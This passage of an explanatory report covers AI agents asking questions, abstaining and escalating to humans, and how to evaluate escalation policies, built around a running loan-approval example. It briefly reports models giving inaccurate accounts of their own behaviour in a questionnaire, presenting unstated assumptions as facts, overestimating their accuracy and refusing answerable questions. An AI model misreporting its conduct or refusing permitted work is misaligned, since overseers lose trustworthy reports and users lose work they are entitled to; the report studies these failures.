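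Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 32.3 percent, while the older GPT-5.5 scores 39.7 percent. Skill at coding doesn't guarantee a good score either. In Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Gemini 4 Argon solves 99.2 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a coding test in which no facts are deliberately withheld.

Training can directly improve the questions an agent asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 tasks of one kind. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received up to 1 more point based on the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks, it asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about when to ask.

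That reward encourages an agent to ask many questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, so asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of finding a gap. A company with busy staff could train an agent to ask fewer questions by raising the penalty.

### How sure a model must be before it acts

An agent that notices it is uncertain must still decide whether to act. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved an application or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a FICO score above 700.

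Researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. A model mostly escalated when it was less accurate than this and mostly acted when it was more accurate.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

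A figure above 100 percent comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would escalate more than half of cases even if it were always right.

A threshold of 53 percent makes sense under the cost rule for abstaining if an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and a threshold of 91 percent makes sense if it is about 11 times as bad. The prompts didn't include these costs, so a lender that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would change its policy on errors without anyone deciding to. Size doesn't predict the threshold, since the larger model was more cautious in the Qwen pair and less cautious in the GPT pair. A lender would have to measure the thresholds of the newer models released since.

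DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of online comments. The method assumes that a model escalates only because its estimated accuracy is low, so a model that escalates loans for some other reason would look underconfident.

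The researchers also tried to correct the behaviour by telling models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The table shows how often two of the models then made the choice with the lower expected penalty.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
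| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, which cancelled the benefit.

Fine-tuning worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen on worked examples of the calculation. For instance, if the model is 70 percent accurate and a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the expected loss from acting is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 escalations, so the model should escalate. After training, it made the right choice in every case except one exactly on the borderline, even on a film-rating dataset it had not trained on. But it could do this only when the prompt stated its accuracy, which an agent reading an unclear payslip is not told. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its share of right choices fell to about 84 percent.

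### Finding the facts that change a plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a test of whether agents ask about the missing facts that matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An operator knows facts that are missing from the records, for example that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00.

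Software that finds optimal plans calculates how much each fact matters. A plan's loss $\ell$ is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. The value of learning a fact $h$ is then

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ is false}),\ \ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ is true})\}.$$

The value of a fact $h$ is the loss that even the safest plan $x$ risks when the agent doesn't know whether $h$ holds. In a task about rides with two vehicles, the deadline for vehicle 1 has a value of 0.353 to an agent that knows only the records. A similar deadline for vehicle 2 has a value of zero, because the same plan is best with or without it. Tang and colleagues call such similar facts *twins*. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1's deadline first.

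A fact can affect the result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so knowing it can't improve the plan. The price of maltose does change the best recipe, so knowing it can help.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Learned facts that matter | Learned twins | Last plan unworkable |
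|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the agents had all the facts from the start, 5 to 28 percent of their first plans were unworkable, so most of the failures in the table come from missing information rather than poor planning. The agents learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the twins. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task and still learned relevant facts 37 percent of the time and twins 39 percent of the time.

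The test is harder than most real conversations because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, though a real dispatcher would probably mention the 10:00 deadline. The four models also don't include the strongest of late 2026, which might choose their questions better.

### What people leave out of their answers

Tests like these usually have a language model play the human. Tang and colleagues checked this substitution by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of the human replies left out the fact needed to correct it. People often wrote only that the plan wouldn't work. An ordinary simulated operator left out the fact in 7 percent of its replies.

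This affected the final plans less than one might expect. On the 22 tasks that people took part in, 7.6 percent of final plans were unworkable with human operators and 6.1 percent with the simulated one. The agent could revise its plan twice, and it could infer from even a bare "no" that something was wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but 40 percent of its plans became workable after rejections. Revisions are useful when a dispatcher checks each plan before any driver leaves, but not if the agent has already sent the technician a refusal.

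### Several agents and one busy person

Answering even a good question takes up someone's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that send their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period it can search the records, do other work or wait, and it can send the person a question at any point. The person is free in only some periods and answers at most one question at a time.

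The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. If the chance that they do is $p$, and each search then finds it with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. After five failures, the next search has about a 2 percent chance, because the fact is probably not there.

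An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds. The first is the number of failed searches after which it should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. With a question already pending, another search is worthwhile as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c.$$

Here $c$ is the penalty for each search, $\eta$ is the penalty for taking up the person's time to answer, $w$ is the penalty for each period of delay, and $a$ is the chance that the person is free in a given period. If $w$ and $\eta$ are 1, $c$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.5, the agent should give up after five failed searches.

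The first threshold also depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits, withdrawing the question if it finds the answer. If the penalty is 8, it should ask after three failures. If it is 60, the agent should search six times before asking, then wait without searching further.

In the model, an agent that has other useful work to do can still do better by asking sooner. Suppose one search settles whether the records hold the fact, there is a 50 percent chance that they do, and an interruption costs 1. With the other costs as before, the expected totals are as follows.

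| Other work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses nothing by searching, and it may spare the person a question. If it has other work left, searching delays that work, whereas the person can answer while the agent continues. A lender's agent that still has to check the price of the car should therefore ask about the payslip first and check the price while it waits. In the example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent with the extra work, but asking first is still the better choice. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask.

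When several AI agents need missing information from the same person, the best order for the person to answer in depends on all the waiting questions. Suppose one task is urgent but its agent will probably find the fact in the records, while a less urgent task probably needs the person. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer the urgent one first. Adding a third task that only the person can resolve can reverse the order of the first two, because the urgent task's agent may find the answer while the person handles the others. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other reduced costs by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three standard rules.

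The model assumes that agents know the chance of finding a fact and that every answer is complete and correct. If people leave out the needed fact as often as they did in Ask2Decide, each question will take more of their time than the model assumes.

### Stated and unstated assumptions

An agent can also assume a value and say so. If the refusal letter had stated the assumption that the payslip figure was for one month, the technician could have corrected it.

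*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often treated them as facts. If a model assumes that a traveller has a car and doesn't say so, the traveller might book a hotel before finding out that the plan depends on driving.

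Asking a model how it handles missing information is not a reliable way to find out. When 14 models were given a questionnaire, 62 percent of their answers were that they state their assumptions and carry on. The same models did so in about 36 percent of the cases where information was missing.

Instructions can fail too. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to switch to the way of handling missing information that they used least. The larger model's use of it rose from 1.6 to 11.6 percent, while the smaller model's stayed at 1.6 percent. By contrast, an instruction to use plenty of decorative symbols raised the use of such symbols to more than 96 percent in both models.

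A single instruction worked much better in a different setting. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models three-part questions and reference material that often covered only some of the parts. For example, an applicant might ask about a foreign degree, an English test and a grade average when the material covers only the first two. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71 percent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90 percent. When Mohammadi added one sentence instructing the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent, respectively.

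The instruction caused Llama to withhold 7 percent of the answers that the material supported. Both models still sometimes overstated the material, for instance by turning "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "no". A stricter grading model found such overstatements in 17 to 19 percent of the parts that the material covered. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person.

The instruction probably worked so well because the model could compare each part of the question with a short text it had been given. The agents in HiL-Bench were also told to ask when they couldn't resolve something, but they first had to discover that a fact was missing. A lender can therefore expect "use only this file" to work better than "ask if you are unsure".

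### Asking too much and asking too little

HiL-Bench and Ask2Decide mainly show agents asking too few questions or asking about the wrong things. HiL-Bench doesn't show how often agents interrupt people with questions when a task is already clear, because all its results on questions come from tasks with missing information. Tang and colleagues tested this for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which asked fewer than 0.1 questions per task when the operator gave it all the facts in the first message.

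In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite problem, an agent that made many unnecessary requests for support. The agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided when to seek support such as more medical evidence for a diagnosis, a resident's preferences for a household robot, or a database tool. The researchers measured how often it acted alone when support would have improved the result. Their own method kept this rate about as low while seeking support far less often. The model is from 2025, and some of the support came from software, which is easier to consult than a person.

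One method estimates how likely support is to improve an AI agent's answer, and the agent seeks support when that likelihood is high enough. But when the agent acts alone, nobody learns whether support would have helped, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The agent therefore also seeks support in a small random share of the cases it would otherwise handle alone.

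How an agent should balance asking needless questions against missing gaps depends on how much harm each error does, which Ask-F1 doesn't take into account. Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks two questions, both on target, has an Ask-F1 of 67 percent but fails the task. An agent that asks 12 questions and uncovers all four gaps has an Ask-F1 of 50 percent and can finish it. The second agent is more useful if eight needless questions do less harm than a failed task.

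If a question takes $2 worth of a loan officer's time and a wrong refusal does $200 of harm, asking is worthwhile whenever the answer has more than a 1 percent chance of preventing a wrong refusal. By that measure, the agent clearly should have asked about the technician's payslip. But if 40 agents each ask the same officer ten one-minute questions a day, answering them takes almost seven hours, and some answers will be late or rushed. The lender could reduce the number of questions by having agents state minor assumptions in the file and ask only before a step that is hard to undo, such as sending a refusal.

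## How to evaluate an escalation policy

An escalation policy determines which cases a system decides and which it passes to a person. A lender that reports only the system's error rate on the cases it decided leaves out the reviewers' mistakes, the time applicants spent waiting, and the applicants who gave up before anyone answered. To judge an escalation or deferral policy, the lender has to follow every application to its end.

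### Following 10,000 applications

Suppose 9,000 people with credit files and 1,000 without apply to a lender. The system escalates 900 of those with files and 800 of those without. Some escalated applicants give up before a reviewer reaches their case, and the reviewers make mistakes.

| | With a file | Without a file | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Escalated | 900 (10%) | 800 (80%) | 1,700 (17%) |
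| Decided by the system | 8,100 | 200 | 8,300 |
| System's errors | 324 (4%) | 30 (15%) | 354 (4.3%) |
| Gave up before review | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Reviewers' errors | 85 of 850 (10%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 205 of 1,450 (14%) |
| No correct decision | 459 (5.1%) | 350 (35%) | 809 (8.1%) |

The lender could truthfully report that it escalates 17 percent of applications and that 4.3 percent of its automatic decisions are wrong, but neither figure shows how people without files fare. They receive only 2.4 percent of the automatic decisions, so doubling the system's error rate for them to 30 percent would raise the overall rate only to 4.6 percent. They also make up almost half of the review queue. More than a third of people without files never get a correct decision, and most of those failures happen after the system escalates the case.

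Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured gaps in accuracy between groups in five datasets of photographs, x-rays and text. In one language task, they let a model abstain on the half of the cases it was least confident about. Its accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 77 to 95 percent for one group, but only from 65 to 75 percent for the group where it had been least accurate. In a hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

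They also propose a comparison that a lender can make between each group's actual error rate and the rate it would have if abstention removed the same share of errors, and the same share of correct decisions, from every group. The made-up lender in the section on abstaining kept 31 of its model's 142 errors and 719 of its 958 correct decisions. Applying those shares to both groups would give error rates of about 4 percent for the large group and 8 percent for the small one, but the actual rates were 3 and 20 percent. The model's lower accuracy for the small group therefore explains only part of the gap. The rest arose because the confidence score was bad at identifying the small group's errors.

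Comparisons between groups can also have missing data. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company checked its own software, which helps health insurers decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The company recorded patients' characteristics only where their clinical notes stated them. A comparison by any characteristic therefore excludes patients whose notes omit it, and they may be the ones with the least complete records.

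### The curve of errors against automation

Each setting of the confidence threshold gives an automation rate and an error rate on the cases the system decides. Plotting the error rate against the automation rate gives a *risk–coverage curve*. If the confidence score is good, the curve stays low until the automation rate is high, because the cases the system would get wrong are the last to be automated. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average error rate over all automation rates, so lower is better.

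The average can be misleading. Suppose two systems each rank ten applications from most to least confident. System A makes one error, on the application it ranks first. System B makes two, on the applications it ranks fifth and sixth.

| Error rate on decided cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding 1 application | 100% | 0% |
| Deciding 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Deciding all 10 | 10% | 20% |
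| Average over all ten settings | 29.3% | 14.9% |

By this measure, B looks twice as good as A, although B makes twice as many errors when it decides every application. A's single error counts at every setting, and it counts most at settings no lender would want, where the system decides only one or two applications.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed dividing the errors by all the cases instead of only the decided ones. In the example, A then averages 10 percent and B 11 percent. They call the area under the new curve AUGRC. With many cases, it equals

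$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-R)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the model's accuracy when it decides every case, and $R$ is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error. Raising either $a$ or $R$ always improves the new area, but not always the older one. If two systems are equally accurate, the new area ranks them by $R$ alone.

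Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets. On five of them, the new measure changed which methods came in the top three. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the older measure had favoured a method that was worse in both accuracy and ranking, because the better method made a few very confident errors. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the older measure was partly penalising flaws in the test data.

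Both areas still average over automation rates that a lender would never choose. Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area when some rates are irrelevant, so a lender that plans to automate between 70 and 90 percent of its decisions could use the area over that range. Some language models learn in training when to refuse and have no threshold to adjust, so they give a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares such a model with a system that has an adjustable threshold by setting the threshold so that both have the same automation rate, then comparing their error rates.

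A lender can also check whether its target is possible at all. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all cases and the system decides a share $c$, then

$$\text{accuracy on decided cases} \le \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

A model that is correct for 80 percent of applicants without files can't decide 90 percent of them with an error rate below 11 percent, however good its confidence score is, because at most 80 of every 90 decisions can be correct. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) applied this check to the diagnosis of rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions*. Eight small language models ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6 percent of cases. Even if they endorsed their first choice for only a tenth of the patients, they could be right at most 46 percent of the time. A hospital that needs higher accuracy for that share of patients has to find a better model,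 because a new confidence score doesn't change the model's answers.

### Counting what errors and reviews cost

These curves usually weight every error equally. Two lenders with identical curves could have very different losses if one errs on $500 loans and the other on $30,000 loans.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and so does refusing a question that has no proper answer. Refusing an answerable question loses 2 points. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But Gemini refused 92 percent of the questions with no proper answer, compared with 62 percent for GPT, and had the higher overall score, 0.82 to 0.73. Half of the questions have no proper answer, which favours a cautious model. The penalties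 are also based on language models' judgments about which mistakes would be worse. A lender would need to use its own mix of cases and its own costs.

Review costs can also change which policy looks best. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested policies on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They used illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. In the main comparison, reviewers made no mistakes.

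| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, with a threshold adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| A model trained to predict errors | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| A hand-built rule | 74.8% | 1.244 |

The hand-built rule caught 93 percent of the model's errors, more than any other policy, but it also had the highest cost in the table. Its daily cost exceeded the 1.0 for reviewing every day. Reviews account for 0.748 of that cost, and the rest corresponds to about six missed warm days in the 1,208 tested. The trained model ranked errors slightly better than ordinary confidence did, but its cost was higher than that of Chow's rule.

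Escalation can lower accuracy when reviewers make mistakes. On one set of escalated days, the model would have been right about 93 percent of the time, so a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time would do worse. The review might still be worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss. Suppose the model calls a day safe with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Accepting the prediction has an expected loss of 5. Sending it to a reviewer who is wrong 10 percent of the time has an expected loss of about 1.8, including the review itself, because most of the reviewer's mistakes are false alarms, which do less harm than missing an unsafe day.

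A policy can avoid all automatic errors by escalating every case. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026), a rule based on the break-even point between the cost of an error and the cost of a review passed every ticket to staff in seven set-ups with language models. This prevented the models' weak confidence scores from causing mistakes, but it automated none of the classification.

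One way to combine these concerns is to set a target reliability for the final decisions and compare how much human review each system needs to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 AI agents and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. To reach a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2 percent of its cases to a human reviewer and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 percent. Chatrath and colleagues chose each policy on one set of cases and tested it on another, because a policy can do well on the first set by luck.

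### How the policy changes the reviewers

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends comparing escalation policies on the defects in the finished work and the minutes that reviewers spent. According to the paper, what reviewers catch depends on their workload, their incentives and how common errors are, so their accuracy under one policy may not predict the results of another.

Workload is the most obvious influence on reviewers' accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load was 50. The mix of cases also matters. In the user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), people whose cases mostly belonged to one class were less accurate on that class. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch wrongly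 to the other answer. A loan officer whose queue is mostly good applicants without files might start refusing some of them for the same reason.

Reviewers may also follow the system's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked the paperwork for court rulings against debtors, with and without AI recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong, people who saw it tended to do slightly worse than people who did not. A lender therefore has to measure its officers' accuracy again whenever it changes its threshold or what it shows them.

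### The field-blanking test

A developer can test how a system treats a missing value by blanking one field in complete applications, running them again and recording the changes in score and route. This compares each applicant only with themselves, so differences between people who do and don't supply the value can't affect the result.

In the earlier example of a blank income field, applicants were split equally among three income levels, and the lender reviewed anyone whose risk of default was between 5 and 50 percent.

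| Income | Score with income shown | Route | Neutral score with income blank | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | Review | 7.3% | Review |
| Middle | 4% | Approve | 7.3% | Review |
| High | 2% | Approve | 7.3% | Review |

Individual scores change, but the average stays at 7.3 percent. If $s(x)$ is the score for a complete application and $s(x_{-j})$ the score with field $j$ blank, a neutral system should show

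$$E\big[s(x_{-j}) - s(x)\big] = 0$$

among applicants who are alike in other respects. If a system scored every blank at 12 percent, the average change would be 4.7 points, and that would be a penalty. It would send exactly the same people to review, so a developer who looked only at routes would miss it.

A neutral score can still increase the number of reviews, from a third of applicants to all of them in this example. That is reasonable for income, which could change the decision. If blanking a field that couldn't affect the decision also sent people to review, the system would delay them unnecessarily.

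Artificial gaps differ from real ones because people who leave a field blank may not resemble people who fill it in. In the Home Credit data, applicants who stated no occupation had fewer payment difficulties than the others, largely because many of them were pensioners. A model trained on those records could rightly give applicants with no stated occupation lower risk scores, yet fail the blanking test when a developer deletes a nurse's occupation. The developer should therefore also compare predicted and actual repayment among people whose data are really missing.

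Real files also tend to lack several fields at once. The hospital technician has no credit score, oldest account or payment history. If the developer blanks only the score, the model can partly reconstruct it from the other two. Blanking income is equally ineffective if the file still contains the ratio of debt to income. A better test removes all the fields that would be missing together.

If the system uses a language model, the evaluation should also test different ways of wording the missing data. The developer could delete the line about occupation, replace it with "not stated", or write that the form did not include the question. In the JevRisk system, comparing the results would show whether the answer about the applicant's ability to repay includes a penalty for the blank. Another check, suggested by Min and colleagues' paired questions, is to keep the blank the same and change only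 the description of the source. The estimated risk should be lower when the source is described as complete than when it is described as partial.

### A uniform-belief test for job applications

*Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) applies a related test to language models that assess job applicants. A GPT-5 judge reads a résumé and gives the probability that the applicant is low, medium or high on each of several criteria. The test adds a criterion from a different occupation, about which the résumé should contain no evidence. The judge passes if it gives each level a probability within 4 percentage points of one third.

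They ran 60 tests on each of two versions of a judge, using 30 résumés with and without a short interview. The first version, which assessed the evidence afresh each time, passed 87 percent of the tests. The second, which also saw its own previous assessment, passed 80 percent, a difference of only about four tests. On another check, in which the applicant repeated earlier evidence, the first version never kept its assessment steady, while the second did so 87 percent of the time. An employer that ran only one of these checks could easily pick the wrong judge.

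Equal probabilities are neutral only if the three levels are equally common. If 70 percent of applicants were really medium, a judge with no evidence should give "medium" a probability of 70 percent. The pass rate also doesn't show whether the failures leaned toward "low", which would hurt applicants, or toward "high". And because the test adds an irrelevant criterion, it can't show what the judge does when a résumé lacks something relevant, such as three years of work history. An employer would need the field-blanking test for that.

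### Measuring outcomes that nobody observed

To evaluate a route, a lender needs to know what would have happened to the same people on another route. Part of this comparison takes no extra work if the system records the model's prediction for every escalated case. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana et al., 2024) subtracts the model's accuracy on the escalated cases from the reviewers' accuracy on them. The difference can be much larger than the change in overall accuracy. If a system escalates 10 percent of cases and overall accuracy rises by 2 points, accuracy on the escalated cases has risen by 20 points.

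In one study of chest x-rays, escalating about a fifth of the cases raised accuracy on men's escalated x-rays by 26 points. The gain for women was smaller and not statistically different from zero. Reviewers may still have helped women, but a hospital that looked only at the average would have no reason to investigate the difference. The calculation also requires the right answer for each case, which a lender doesn't have for people it refused because of selective labels.

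*Random assignment* gives a fair comparison of whole routes. Suppose a lender takes 4,000 borderline applications, randomly sends half to reviewers and decides the rest automatically. As before, it earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan, loses 900 on a default and pays 30 for each review.

| | Review | Automatic decision |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gave up before a decision | 200 | 0 |
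| Approved | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Defaulted | 60 (5%) | 70 (7%) |
| Repaid | 1,140 | 930 |
| Lender's profit per applicant | $3 | $15 |

Review leads to a lower default rate and 210 more repaid loans, but the automatic route earns the lender five times as much. The lender's comparison has to include the 200 people in the review group who gave up, because leaving them out would make review look better than it was. Even with this many applicants, the difference in default rates is only about as large as chance can plausibly produce.

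The comparison assumes that chance alone determined each person's route and that one person's route didn't affect anyone else. An experiment that overloads the reviewers violates the second assumption, because every extra case makes the others wait. For hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends comparing at least four arrangements: a person alone, a person with an AI prediction, a person with a prediction and the evidence for it, and a system that can defer or request information. It also recommends checking whether reviewers rely on the system more for some groups than for others.

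If a lender can't assign cases at random, it can compare those just above the escalation threshold with those just below, much as Khoei did with FICO cutoffs. Palomba and colleagues explain that this works if the accuracy of both the model and the reviewers would change smoothly across the threshold. The result applies only to cases near the threshold, so the lender learns little about the technician if people with empty files score far above it.

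Differences among reviewers can help too. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to two officers. Out of every 100, the strict officer approves 60, of whom 3 default, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 5.2 default. The lenient officer's 20 extra approvals lead to 2.2 extra defaults, a rate of 11 percent. If the lender breaks even at a default rate of 10 percent, the lenient officer is approving slightly too many.

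This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would. If the strict officer favours seasonal workers and the lenient one distrusts them, the 11 percent mixes two groups. The calculation also assumes that the officers affect repayment only through whom they approve, which would be false if one of them offered smaller loans. It does not cover the 20 applicants whom both officers refuse.

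When none of these methods is possible, the lender can calculate *bounds*, the best and worst results that fit the data. Suppose reviewers approve 700 people, of whom 35 default, and refuse 300. If the refused people had received loans, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the default rate for all 1,000 would be between 3.5 and 33.5 percent. These bounds require no assumptions about the refused people, but they are too wide to be very useful.

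An assumption can narrow the range of possible default rates among refused applicants. If 5 percent of approved applicants default, and refused applicants would default at least as often but at most four times as often, the rate for refused applicants is between 5 and 20 percent. A lender that breaks even at 10 percent still can't tell whether the reviewers were right to refuse them. More data of the same kind won't help, because the uncertainty comes from the missing outcomes. A similar assumption settled very little in Bücker's reanalysis of German loan applications, which suggests that such assumptions will often be too weak to decide the question.

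### What to monitor after launch

A policy that passed its tests can get worse without any change to the model. The first sign may be a growing queue, since the error rate on decided cases can stay the same while the queue grows. If the system escalates 100 applications a day and reviewers finish 90, 300 people are waiting after 30 working days, and a newly escalated applicant waits more than three days. After 90 working days, 900 people are waiting and the delay is ten days.

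The lender should measure time to decision separately for each group. In the example at the start of this section, suppose automatic decisions are immediate and reviews take five days. The median applicant gets an immediate answer, because the system decides 83 percent of cases, but the median applicant without a file waits five days. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such delays could support a discrimination claim, and measuring each group separately would show how long the delays are. The lender must include people who are still waiting or have given up, because an average of only completed cases will make delays look shorter when the slowest cases never finish.

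The rate at which reviewers overturn the system's decisions is harder to interpret. Anterior's software escalated 4,035 of the 7,166 requests in its review, and reviewers judged 203 of those escalations, or 5 percent, unnecessary. A low rate can mean that the system chooses well or that reviewers readily agree with it. To tell the difference, a lender can give reviewers a random sample of cases without showing them what the system did. The sample should include cases the system decided itself, since nobody would otherwise check those. Successful appeals are also worth counting, but many people with good grounds never appeal.

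Finally, people may learn how to trigger or avoid escalation. If a blank income field leads to a review and reviewers are lenient, applicants with low incomes have a reason to leave it blank. The lender can watch for a sudden rise in blanks, or for an unusual number of cases just to one side of the threshold. This clustering would also undermine the comparison of cases near the threshold.

Staff can also game the escalation trigger. Suppose managers promise to cut escalations from 17 to 10 percent, and clerks respond by typing a typical salary into every blank income field. Escalations fall and decisions come faster, but the system can no longer detect the missing data, and it approves or refuses people based on incomes that clerks made up. The lender could catch this by counting how many applications report exactly the same salary.
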